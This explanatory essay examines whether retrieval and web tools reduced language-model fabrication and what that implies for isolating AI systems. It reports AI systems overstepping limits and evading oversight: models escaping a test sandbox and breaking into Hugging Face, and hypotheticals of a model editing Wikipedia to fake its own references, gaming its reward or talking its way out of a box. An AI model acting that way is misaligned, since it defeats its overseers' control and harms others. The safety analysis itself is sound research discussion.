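# Whether tools and retrieval made AI systems more reliable, and what that shows about isolation as a safety measure

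## What tools were meant to fix and what isolation was meant to prevent

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Early models worked closed-book, meaning they looked nothing up and answered only from what training had stored in their parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. They wrote fluently but were often wrong. Developers later gave them tool access, partly to stop them from making things up. Tool access lets a model call an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and use the output.

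Writers on AI safety had meanwhile proposed isolating very capable systems. Isolation, also called boxing, means running an AI system without access to outside networks or tools, on the premise that a system that can't reach the world can do it little harm. Whether the success of tools counts against that premise depends first on which problem each measure addressed. Tools were meant to improve reliability, meaning how often a system answered correctly or rightly declined to answer, while isolation was meant to prevent harmful actions.

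### Why a closed-book model fabricates

Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact without a basis. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

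Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to the distribution of text in a huge corpus whose statements aren't labeled true or false. "He was born on 15 June" is a plausible sentence about almost any man, so a model with no usable record of the date can still finish the sentence fluently.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a sorting task in which half the items come from the training text, which the authors generously assume to be free of errors, and half are random errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: accept a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Then

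err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_sort is its failure rate on the sorting task. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted strings and their total probability in the training text.

The sorter accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many errors also generates them often. Valid strings that the sorter wrongly rejects fall below this threshold. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does, but the valid strings there can hold only a small part of it, so the rest falls on errors. For birthdays, the middle term of the bound is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the sorting task is nearly hopeless because no pattern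 links a name to a date. The same paper derives a rule of thumb from this: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Earlier measurements fit the theory. For each of thousands of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer (Dante and Florence, say). The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. The rare questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant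 to a sample of questions, and accuracy fell sharply on the questions in that sample that had originally had many relevant documents. Their method of identifying relevant documents was rough, and only about 60% of the documents in a checked sample held relevant information, but the retraining test strongly suggests that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that, to do well on rare facts through scale alone, a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters. That figure is based on models from 2022 and is too dated to rely on now, but the problem remains. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still surveys methods for coping with it.

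Thin memory explains why a model lacks the answer. It doesn't explain why the model fails to admit as much, which the literature calls abstention. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper, shows the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

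| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for an error. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. (The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, which seems to be a slip.)

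Later training can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human annotators often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Companies train reward models on those preferences and then tune the language model to get high scores from the reward models, so a plausible invention can score higher than an honest "not sure".

Researchers disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it would be easy to build a system that never fabricates. It would answer what it could from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are probably compatible, because the proof appears to count any response other than the true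 answer as a failure, including "I don't know". Tools give a model the database and the calculator, but they don't make it abstain when neither has the answer.

### Retrieval, code execution and citations

Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a question and adding them to the model's input before it answers. In a common design, software converts each passage in a collection into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question the same way and gives the model the few passages whose lists match most closely. The collection may be the live web, reached through a search engine, or a frozen corpus, which is a stored set of documents that doesn't change. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its usual name, often shortened to RAG, and reported that it produced more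 specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieval. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separates retrieval and generation from a further step, knowledge integration, in which the system has to reconcile the retrieved text with what the model learned in training. The answer can go wrong at that step even when the search goes well. Retrieval also doesn't change the incentive to guess, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

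Code execution can fix some errors that don't come from missing documents. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Language models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters, which makes counting letters awkward. With code execution, the model writes a short program, here one line that counts a character in a word. Surrounding software runs the program in an interpreter and adds the result to the model's input. The result is either the program's output, in this case 1, or an error message. The model then answers, or corrects the program and tries again. The number now comes from a computation instead of a prediction about likely text, but the interpreter can't check whether the program computes what the user wanted to know.

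A citation attaches a source to a claim so that a reader can check it. The system records which page each retrieved passage came from, the model adds markers to its answer that point to those passages, and the reader can open the source and compare. Without retrieval, a model can make up a reference. Asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular models gave three different titles, all wrong, and two also named the wrong university. Retrieval largely removes that failure, because the system can only fetch pages that exist. It does not guarantee citation support, which means that the source backs the claim attached to it.

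### What isolation was meant to prevent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed boxing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one of several ways to limit what a very capable AI system could do. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), which tabulates his proposals, defines boxing as "physical or informational containment, limiting sensors and actuators". An account of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes physical containment as removing robotic arms and similar devices, leaving the system only a few specified ways to act, and perhaps building a Faraday cage around it in case it learns to send radio signals from its own circuits. These measures are meant to stop a system from acting on the world against its makers' wishes. They do not prevent false answers, since a fully isolated model can still make up a person's birthday. *Superintelligence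 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, also notes a drawback of boxing, which is that an AI system must interact with the world to be of any use.

### WebGPT, where both concerns met

In December 2021 OpenAI faced both concerns in one project. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that could use the web. OpenAI said in its announcement that it gave the model web access because GPT-3 tended to "hallucinate" when a task required obscure real-world knowledge.

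The browser was text only. At each step, the software gave the model a summary containing the question, the passages collected so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model replied with one command. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, jump to the top, go back, quote a passage, or stop, either to write an answer or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial. It had no command for filling in a form or posting anything. Any text that wasn't a valid command still used up a step, and the tests allowed at most 100 steps. The software then produced a new summary, which was the model's only record of what it had done.

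When the model issued a quote command, the software searched the current page for the exact words. If it found them, it stored the extract with the page's title and domain name, so an invented quotation would fail. If browsing ended with at least one stored extract, the software showed the model the question and the extracts, and the model used the extracts to write an answer with numbered references.

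GPT-3 had not been trained on the command format, so people had to demonstrate it. Contractors, most of them with a university degree, used a graphical version of the same browser to answer around 6,000 questions, spending about 15 minutes on each. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained GPT-3 to copy these demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers with their references and chose the better one, and trained a reward model to predict the choice. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

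For the comparisons, contractors were instructed to check whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim. They did not have to determine whether the claim was true, which would have been slow and subjective.

Judges compared answers to new questions from the same forum on overall usefulness. They preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For fairness, WebGPT's citations were removed in the Reddit comparison. On factual accuracy alone, WebGPT did about as well as the demonstrators.

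TruthfulQA, a set of questions built to draw out popular misconceptions, was a harder test. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, above every GPT-3 baseline at all three model sizes and with both prompts. The comparison is imperfect because people graded WebGPT while an automated metric graded GPT-3. Non-answers also counted as true. These included the roughly 3% of WebGPT's answers left blank by a length cut-off, and the "I have no comment" that the largest GPT-3 model gave to 49% of the questions with one of the prompts. The figure for true and informative answers is therefore the more reliable measure. WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer, and sometimes based it on a bad page. One such answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

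A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix better isolates the browser's effect. The team tuned GPT-3 on the same 256 trivia questions twice, once with WebGPT's output in the input and once without. Accuracy was 69.5% with it and 58.7% without. On questions that shared neither wording nor answers with the dataset's training portion, where memory helps least, accuracy was 52.4% with it and 39.0% without. WebGPT had also learned from a further 143 demonstrations on trivia of this kind, so the gap may slightly overstate the browser's benefit.

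None of these tests measured fabrication directly. Nakano and colleagues distinguished falsehoods that a model copies from people, such as superstitions about broken mirrors, from those it produces by failing at its task, which include most fabrications. TruthfulQA tests for the first kind. The researchers believed that WebGPT produced fewer of the second kind than GPT-3 on their main dataset, but they had not tested this because labelers found subtle fabrications hard to spot. They based their belief on an earlier study of retrieval in conversation and on WebGPT's accuracy, which was roughly equal to that of humans. The errors they did see were mostly slips in paraphrasing or combining sources. Other studies directly compared results with search switched on and off.

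The team warned that the browser might make some problems worse. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. People already tend to trust automated systems too much, and WebGPT could make more mistakes than a person would on unfamiliar kinds of question. If readers stopped checking its answers, fewer errors could do as much damage as before.

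Nakano and colleagues also warned that the training method favoured persuasive references over ones that fairly represent the evidence, because contractors rewarded answers whose references convinced them. They thought WebGPT already showed signs of this, since it usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and they expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable. They suggested debate as one remedy, with models searching for evidence on both sides of a claim.

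Nakano and colleagues' last warning, for which they cited Bostrom, concerned web access itself. If the browser had let the model fill in forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Had it happened to do this during training, the reward would have reinforced the behavior, even though no human had demonstrated it. The team judged the actual risk very low, because the model could only send searches and follow existing links, and GPT-3 was far too weak to exploit those abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that even following links can have side effects. Developers could keep the list of commands short, but later models were bound to be more capable. Nakano and colleagues therefore concluded that the more capable a model is, the heavier the burden should be of proving it safe before giving it web access, whether during training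 or afterwards. They also called for tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploits its access.

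## Three views of what the gains show about isolation

WebGPT gave up some isolation for more accurate answers, and people who worried about the same long-term dangers disagreed over whether that was wise. Some thought the gains showed that the drawbacks of isolation outweigh its benefits. Others replied that a model can answer more accurately and still do harm. A third group accepted the trade for a model as weak as GPT-3 but expected it to get worse as models improved. Much of this debate took place in 2022, first in a post by WebGPT's project lead, Jacob Hilton, and later in a long online forum exchange between the project's critics and defenders.

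### The case for a weaker model with more access

Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, responded to the criticism that projects like his encourage researchers to give AI access to the outside world. He argued that as models become more capable, they need less of this access to do harm. He concluded that only severe restrictions would give meaningful protection, and that these would hinder research to a degree he found hard to justify.

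One defender of WebGPT in the forum exchange described this as an explicit trade-off. A developer who wants a certain amount of useful work from a model can train a very capable one and cut it off from the world, or train a less capable one and let it search. The defender wanted "dumber models doing more useful things" because they thought most of the catastrophic risk comes from intelligence itself. They feared models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand, or that behave well only while that serves their goals. They argued that cutting off the web would add "a tiny bit of safety", but the developer would then need a smarter model to make up for the lost usefulness.

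The defender also thought that isolation creates false confidence. A model that could do serious damage with web access could very likely do it without, so if a company relied on isolation, a single leak could be disastrous. Such a model would also have better ways to cause trouble than through a browser, including access to the company's internal systems and a role in building its successors.

Both Hilton and the defender saw value in early failures. Hilton argued that connecting weak models exposes problems while the stakes are low and gives institutions practice handling them. The defender expected that if a successor to WebGPT learned to game its reward, the example would teach researchers a lot while doing almost no direct harm.

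In this argument, the gains in reliability measure what a developer gives up by isolating a model. GPT-3 did better on trivia with WebGPT's output, so a developer who keeps GPT-3 isolated must accept the lower score or train a stronger model.

WebGPT's main critic in the exchange didn't accept that intelligence and access trade off along a single scale. The critic argued that isolation also controls what a model knows, and that a developer might prefer a model that excels at its task and is ignorant of much else. In a later discussion, another forum user proposed training a model on text with every mention of humans and computers removed, then testing it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Others doubted that such a model could produce much of use, and suspected it would work out that humans exist anyway.

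The critic also argued that restrictions don't have to be severe to help. Even a partial restriction makes it harder for a model to build an accurate picture of the world or to learn how to manipulate people. If a capable model needs very little access to do great harm, that looks like a reason to restrict access more, however inconvenient.

Another difficulty is that the bargain lowers risk only if the developer settles for the weaker model. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes companies connecting advanced models to the internet as fast as they can because connected models make more money. It adds that a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one. Developers have mostly increased capability and access together instead of making the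 trade the defender recommended.

### The case that reliability and containment are separate problems

On this view, fabrication is a fault in what a model writes, while containment depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do, so progress on one need not mean progress on the other. Another participant in the exchange called connecting language models to the internet "terrifying", but granted that it might make them more accurate.

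The main critic made a similar argument when someone asked how building a more truthful AI could be bad. The critic objected to the method, calling it "reinforcement learning on the internet". Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The critic feared that training on the live web would reward a model for pursuing goals over many steps, in a place where its actions can have permanent effects and people can hardly supervise them.

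The defender replied that WebGPT's reward came only from human judgments of its answers and browsing, not from any long-term effect on the web. The critic's label was also imprecise, since the best version of WebGPT learned to browse by copying people. But the critic was mostly worried about the research that would follow, and a description of WebGPT can't show whether that worry was justified.

The defender doubted that WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. The critic thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since the project took up perhaps 4–5% of the company's research staff. The defender meant direct risk, while the critic also included the project's effect on OpenAI's commercial success and its general skill at reinforcement learning. Both figures were guesses, and neither person based theirs on how accurate WebGPT's answers were.

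Security specialists reasoned in much the same way in July 2026, after OpenAI's models got out of a test sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saunders, in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* (2026), quotes Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, calling it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, who investigates security breaches, blamed whoever built the sandbox, which had a connection to the open internet for installing software packages. Their diagnosis would be the same for a model that never fabricated anything.

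The two problems are harder to separate when a system acts on its own answers. A chatbot that invents a file name gives a user bad advice, but an agent with access to the user's computer may delete the wrong file. Better reliability would prevent some of these accidents, but it would not stop an accurate model from taking a harmful action to reach its goal. Even if the two problems are kept apart, a developer deciding whether to connect a model still has to weigh the accidents and false answers avoided against the new dangers.

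### The case that the trade gets worse with capability

Hilton's premise, that capable models need less access to do harm, can also support more caution about access. The WebGPT team wanted the burden of proof to grow with capability. The project's main critic agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet wasn't risky at its level of ability, so the disagreement was about later models.

Two capability thresholds clarify the disagreement. At the first, a model could do serious damage if it had web access. At the second, which is higher, it could do the same from inside a sandbox. Isolation prevents little below the first threshold, because the model is too weak to do much harm anyway, and it fails above the second. It protects people only from models between the two, so its value depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how long developers work with models in that range.

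Hilton raised this possibility himself. He wrote that he didn't currently find it persuasive but would like to hear a stronger version, and he suggested that researchers think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. The critic answered that work in the middle range was the plan behind much alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers would use capable but not fully trustworthy models to help solve the problem while keeping them contained. The critic cited a post from the same year in which OpenAI said that models doing alignment research wouldn't need unrestricted internet access.

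Other participants thought this misread the laboratories. One of them could name hardly anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing. This participant suggested that OpenAI might mean isolating a model during training so that it turned out well, rather than confining a hostile one afterwards. The defender expected other AI systems to do more than any box to prevent an uprising.

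A more recent version of the argument applies within a single task. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says OpenAI was wrong to rely on one assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test. A system can acquire new capabilities during a long task. Each time it does, Alabi wants a new decision about which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

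This position requires the danger to grow faster than the benefit as models get stronger, because stronger models may also get more out of their tools. The thresholds are also hard to locate in advance, and a developer may discover that a model has passed c₁ because it has already done some damage.

### Which claims about isolation a fall in fabrication can refute

The premise that an isolated AI is a safe one can stand for three different claims, and each needs different evidence to refute it.

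| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| An isolated system is safe | An isolated system that does harm |
| Connecting a system makes it more dangerous on balance | A system whose total expected harm stays the same or falls when someone connects it |
| Connection adds routes to harm for a given system | A connection that gives the system no new way to do harm |

Whether an isolated system is safe depends on what counts as harm. If a false answer about a drug dose counts, closed-book fabrication already shows that isolated systems can be unsafe. Experiments with tools can add evidence about the cause. If a model fabricates less when it can search, then isolation caused some of the fabrication and the harm that came from it.

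If harm means acting on the world against people's wishes, a fall in fabrication is irrelevant to the claim. What matters is how isolated a system can be and still be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be "safe, but useless". They argue that a useful boxed system still has to communicate with someone. If a superhuman AI designs new technology for that person, she will have to carry out steps she doesn't understand, and the AI will then act on the world through her. This argument is strong for a system whose work nobody can check, but weak for one that answers trivia.

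Yudkowsky also reports that he once played a boxed AI in a private chat and persuaded the other player to let him out. A single anecdote can't show how often this would work. A more practical problem is that a developer can believe a system is isolated when it isn't, as the escapes of 2026 showed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI had meant its sandbox to keep the models off the internet.

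The claim about danger on balance is where a fall in fabrication counts for something without settling the matter. When a developer connects a system,

change in expected harm = added harm from actions − harm avoided from false answers

A study of fabrication helps to estimate only the last term. In an invented example, a system answers a million questions, and search cuts its rate of fabrication from 10% to 5%, which prevents 50,000 false answers. If each would have cost its reader a dollar on average, the benefit is $50,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million incident has an expected cost of $50,000, which cancels that benefit. For GPT-3 with a text-only browser, the added harm from actions was probably close to zero, so even a modest benefit could refute the claim for that system. The same fall in fabrication might not be nearly enough to refute it for a model that can break into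 other companies' computers.

Even the last term depends on more than the fabrication rate. Some false answers do far more damage than others, and readers may stop checking answers, as the WebGPT paper warned.

The defender's bargain compares a weaker connected model with a stronger isolated one that is equally useful, whereas the claim about danger on balance compares the same model with and without a connection. Connecting a model could make it more dangerous and still be the safer choice if the alternative was to train a much more intelligent one. The bargain therefore depends on whether a small model with tools can match a larger one without them, and whether the larger model, kept isolated, is in fact more dangerous than the small connected one.

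A fall in fabrication does not affect the claim about added routes. The Wikipedia edit that worried the WebGPT team would require a browser that can submit forms, but the model would not have to make anything up. Even a browser that only follows links adds some routes. Following a link sends a GET request, which by the standard should only fetch a page, but some websites log a user out or delete a file when they receive one. Searching a frozen corpus on the same machine adds far less. The claim is true almost by definition of any connection that allows new actions, and the defender could accept it while insisting that the added routes are minor.

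### Whether checkable answers make a system easier to oversee

Some researchers do connect the problem of unreliable answers with that of harmful actions. If truthful answers with references help people supervise an AI system, then making the system more reliable could also reduce harmful actions, and it would be a mistake to treat the two problems as entirely separate.

*WebGPT* says the model was made to collect references so that human evaluation would be easier. Hilton saw work on truthfulness as practice for aligning far more capable systems. He focused on negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have understood this. He proposed that in ordinary use 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers should be unable to get the model to produce one within ten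 messages. The introduction to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that truthfulness is a more concrete target than avoiding AI risk in general, and that the two are similar enough that work on one should teach researchers something about the other.

Several things have to happen for references to lead to safer actions. References have to make answers easier to judge. When developers train a model on those better judgments, it has to become more truthful. That truthfulness has to extend from facts about the world to the model's own plans, and people have to learn of a harmful plan early enough to stop it.

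The first step in this chain is credible because a person can compare a claim with a quoted passage much faster than they can research the question from scratch. The next step, training on the resulting judgments, is less certain, as the WebGPT team acknowledged. Whether training on human approval teaches a model to deceive its judges depends on how hard it is to fool them compared with doing the task properly. References should make judges harder to fool, provided the judges check them.

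The step from facts to plans is the weakest. Retrieval reduces fabrication largely by supplying information that the model lacked. A model that gives the right birthday because a search found it is better informed, but not necessarily more honest. Hilton allowed for such gains in ability as long as they didn't become the main focus of the work. He also cited an argument that an AI free of all negligent falsehoods would in some sense be aligned already, which is plausible if "all" includes statements about its own intentions. But no web page records what a model intends, so a citation can't back up the model's account of its plans. A log of its actions would be better evidence, and the surrounding software can keep one even if the model often fabricates.

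The main critic worries that tool access can make the final answer easier to check but the work behind it harder to supervise. A closed-book answer is a single piece of text, while an answer from a browsing session also has a history of searches and clicks, any of which may have had effects of its own. A patient person could have read the whole record of a WebGPT session, but that becomes impractical when a system takes thousands of steps. References probably improve oversight of factual claims, but the case that they help people oversee actions is weak.

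### The facts that would decide between the views

How much the views differ depends partly on the size of the gains. If search removes most fabrication, a developer gives up a lot by keeping a model isolated, and the bargain looks attractive. If search removes little fabrication or adds new errors, the developer gives up less, and the argument that isolation sacrifices too much loses much of its force. It also matters whether readers can check the answers, because checking can limit the harm from false ones and may help with oversight. Citations give people little control if nobody opens them or they don't support the claims.

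There are many designs between full web access and none, though the 2022 exchange mostly considered only those two. About six months before WebGPT, researchers at Facebook published a system in which one model wrote a search query and the software returned a set of documents, with no command for following links. Hilton also noted that researchers could pursue truthful AI with less interaction than WebGPT had. If a frozen corpus provides most of the gain in reliability, developers don't need the live web to get it, and the gain is hardly an argument against isolating models from the web. The case against isolation is much stronger if accuracy depends on live pages and many rounds of browsing.

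It remains unclear how the benefits and dangers of tools change as models improve. A stronger model remembers more facts, which may leave less for search to correct, but it may also search more skilfully and take on work that is impossible without tools. It can also do more damage through the same connection and is more likely to escape a sandbox. If models become dangerous with web access long before they can escape isolation, isolation is worth a good deal of lost accuracy during the period in between. The defender is right that the web connection matters much less than the decision to build a more capable model if models become able to do serious harm online and to escape isolation at nearly the same time.

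## How far retrieval and web search reduce fabrication

A developer who isolates a model gives up whatever accuracy search would have added. Researchers can measure that loss fairly directly by asking one model the same questions with search on and with search off. How much search helps depends heavily on the kind of question, partly because of how retrieval works.

### How a passage gets into an answer

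*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) describes a design typical of that period. The system searched a stored copy of Wikipedia. A neural network called an encoder turns the conversation and each passage into lists of numbers, and the system ranks passages by their dot product with the conversation. To calculate a dot product, it multiplies two lists position by position and adds up the results. If the conversation were encoded as (2, 0, 1), a passage encoded as (3, 1, 0) would score 6 and a passage encoded as (0, 4, 2) would score 2. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, usually five in these experiments.

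Dot products are fast enough to compare a question with millions of passages, but the encoder has to condense each passage before anyone asks a question, so it may lose a detail needed for the answer. A network that processes the question and passage together ranks passages better but is far too slow to run on the whole collection. Some designs therefore use dot products to pick a shortlist and a slower network to re-rank it.

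Shuster and colleagues compared several ways of combining the chosen passages in a reply. Write x for the conversation, z for a passage and y₁, y₂ and so on for the words of the reply. In a method called RAG-Sequence, the probability of the reply is

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y₁…y_{i−1})

and in RAG-Token it is

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y_i | x, z, y₁…y_{i−1})

Here p(z|x) is the weight the ranking gives a passage. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole reply given each passage, then averages over the passages. RAG-Token averages over the passages at every word, so it can take one word from one passage and the next from another.

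Suppose a search returns two equally weighted passages about different men with the same name, one born in Lyon in 1950 and the other in Paris in 1970. If the model always copies from the passage it is using, RAG-Sequence gives each correct pairing half the time, because it uses one passage for the whole reply. RAG-Token chooses the city and the year separately, so half of its replies wrongly pair Lyon with 1970 or Paris with 1950.

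Current chat models generally read all the retrieved text in one long input. In most commercial systems the model also decides whether to search and what to search for.

Reading a fact is easier for a model than recalling it. Recalling a birthday requires a record of that particular date in the model's parameters, while reading one requires only the general skill of finding the relevant words in a text and repeating them. The model practices that skill on nearly every document in its training data.

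*Search From the Start* (2026) offers some evidence that reading and recall are separate abilities. It describes small models that learned to use search during pretraining. Without search, one with 400 million parameters correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in a regularly updated test of factual knowledge, compared with 5.8% for an ordinary model of the same size. With search, the first model's score rose to 21.8%. A language model graded the answers.

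The researchers also tested both kinds of model on pairs of answers, one supported by evidence and one fabricated, and checked which answer each model rated as more probable. The search-trained model's advantage was smaller when the input contained no passage or an irrelevant one. The training had apparently improved its use of evidence but done little for its memory.

Errors can still enter at every step. The model may not search, or may search for the wrong thing. The ranking may miss the best passage, and a passage may be false or out of date. The model may also misread a good passage or add details it doesn't contain.

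An experiment by Shuster and colleagues suggests how much the ranking mattered in 2021. They scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of a model's replies overlapped with the passage a human speaker had relied on at the same point in the conversation. The model scored 17.7 without retrieval, 26.0 with it, and 61.2 when the researchers gave it the human's passage directly. Other passages could also have supported a good reply, so the gap between the last two scores probably exaggerates the effect of poor ranking, but much of the benefit evidently depended on finding the right text.

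### The early finding in conversation

The WebGPT team argued that browsing probably reduced fabrication, citing a study by Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research. Shuster's team built eight versions of BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters, that used retrieval. They tested the models on conversations between pairs of paid volunteers, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. The topics of these conversations did not appear in the training conversations.

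Judges checked a sample of 100 replies for factual errors. They found at least one in 68.2% of BART-Large's replies and in 7.9% to 21.5% of those from versions with retrieval, a reduction of 68% to 88%. In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART-Large wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval correctly gave his birth year as 1977.

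The judges found some correct information in at least 81% of replies from the models with retrieval, compared with 34% for BART-Large, so the models with retrieval weren't avoiding fabrication just by saying less.

The study's judges were researchers from the same laboratory, and next to each reply they saw the retrieved passage that most resembled it, so they could probably tell which replies came from a model with retrieval. BART-Large was also much smaller than current models and made far more errors in ordinary conversation. The drop of more than two-thirds is good evidence that retrieval can work, but it's a poor guide to how much retrieval helps today.

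RAG-Token made errors in 17.0% of replies and RAG-Sequence in 9.6%, as the example of the two men suggests. But the most accurate version also drew on several passages at once, so mixing passages doesn't always lead to more errors. That version's error rate rose from 7.9% with five passages to 19.8% with 25. Another reply about Henry called him the current manager of Monaco, which had been true when the copy of Wikipedia was made.

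### The same model with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and performance report published with the model's release, has the clearest comparison from a large developer. OpenAI used questions from two public sources, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact contains prompts for detailed answers about general concepts or specific subjects such as people and places, while FActScore contains prompts for biographies.

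OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, graded the answers. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and another looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one as true, false or unsure. OpenAI calls the resulting error rate a hallucination rate, but it covers any false claim, including one that a model copied from an inaccurate web page.

The table compares OpenAI's figures for o3 and GPT-5-thinking, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5. The last column is the difference between the two rates, per 1,000 claims.

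| Questions | Model | Browsing off | Browsing on | Errors avoided per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% | 4 |
| LongFact, concepts | o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 14 |
| LongFact, objects | GPT-5-thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% | 6 |
| LongFact, objects | o3 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 28 |
| FActScore | GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 27 |
| FActScore | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 185 |

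In 1,000 claims from biographies, o3 made about 242 errors without browsing and 57 with it. GPT-5-thinking made 37 without it and 10 with it. Browsing removed 76% of o3's errors and 73% of GPT-5-thinking's, but it prevented 185 errors for o3 and only 27 for GPT-5-thinking. Isolating o3 would therefore have caused nearly seven times as many additional errors as isolating GPT-5-thinking. A developer weighing the benefit of web access against its risks needs the number of errors prevented, because that number can shrink while the percentage stays the same.

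Browsing removed only 24% to 43% of the errors on LongFact. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that such tests tend to use topics the web covers extensively. A model has probably learned these topics well in training, so a search has fewer errors to correct.

OpenAI's figures warrant some caution because the company tested and graded its own models, and o3 graded its own answers. Also, if the model and the grader both browse, they may rely on the same mistaken page. The grader will then mark a false claim as true, which would make browsing look better than it is.

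OpenAI also measured errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model with web access. With browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were wrong. Human checkers agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and OpenAI concluded from reviewing the disagreements that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Both error rates are well above the same models' reported rates on LongFact and FActScore with browsing on, so those tests probably understate how often people encounter errors in practice. OpenAI did not report comparable figures with browsing off.

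### Independent tests in 2026

Fan and colleagues wanted questions that would stay hard for a model with search. They held three-turn conversations with models about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. For every subject except programming, it broke answers into separate claims, fetched the full text of the cited sources where it could, and checked each claim against those sources.

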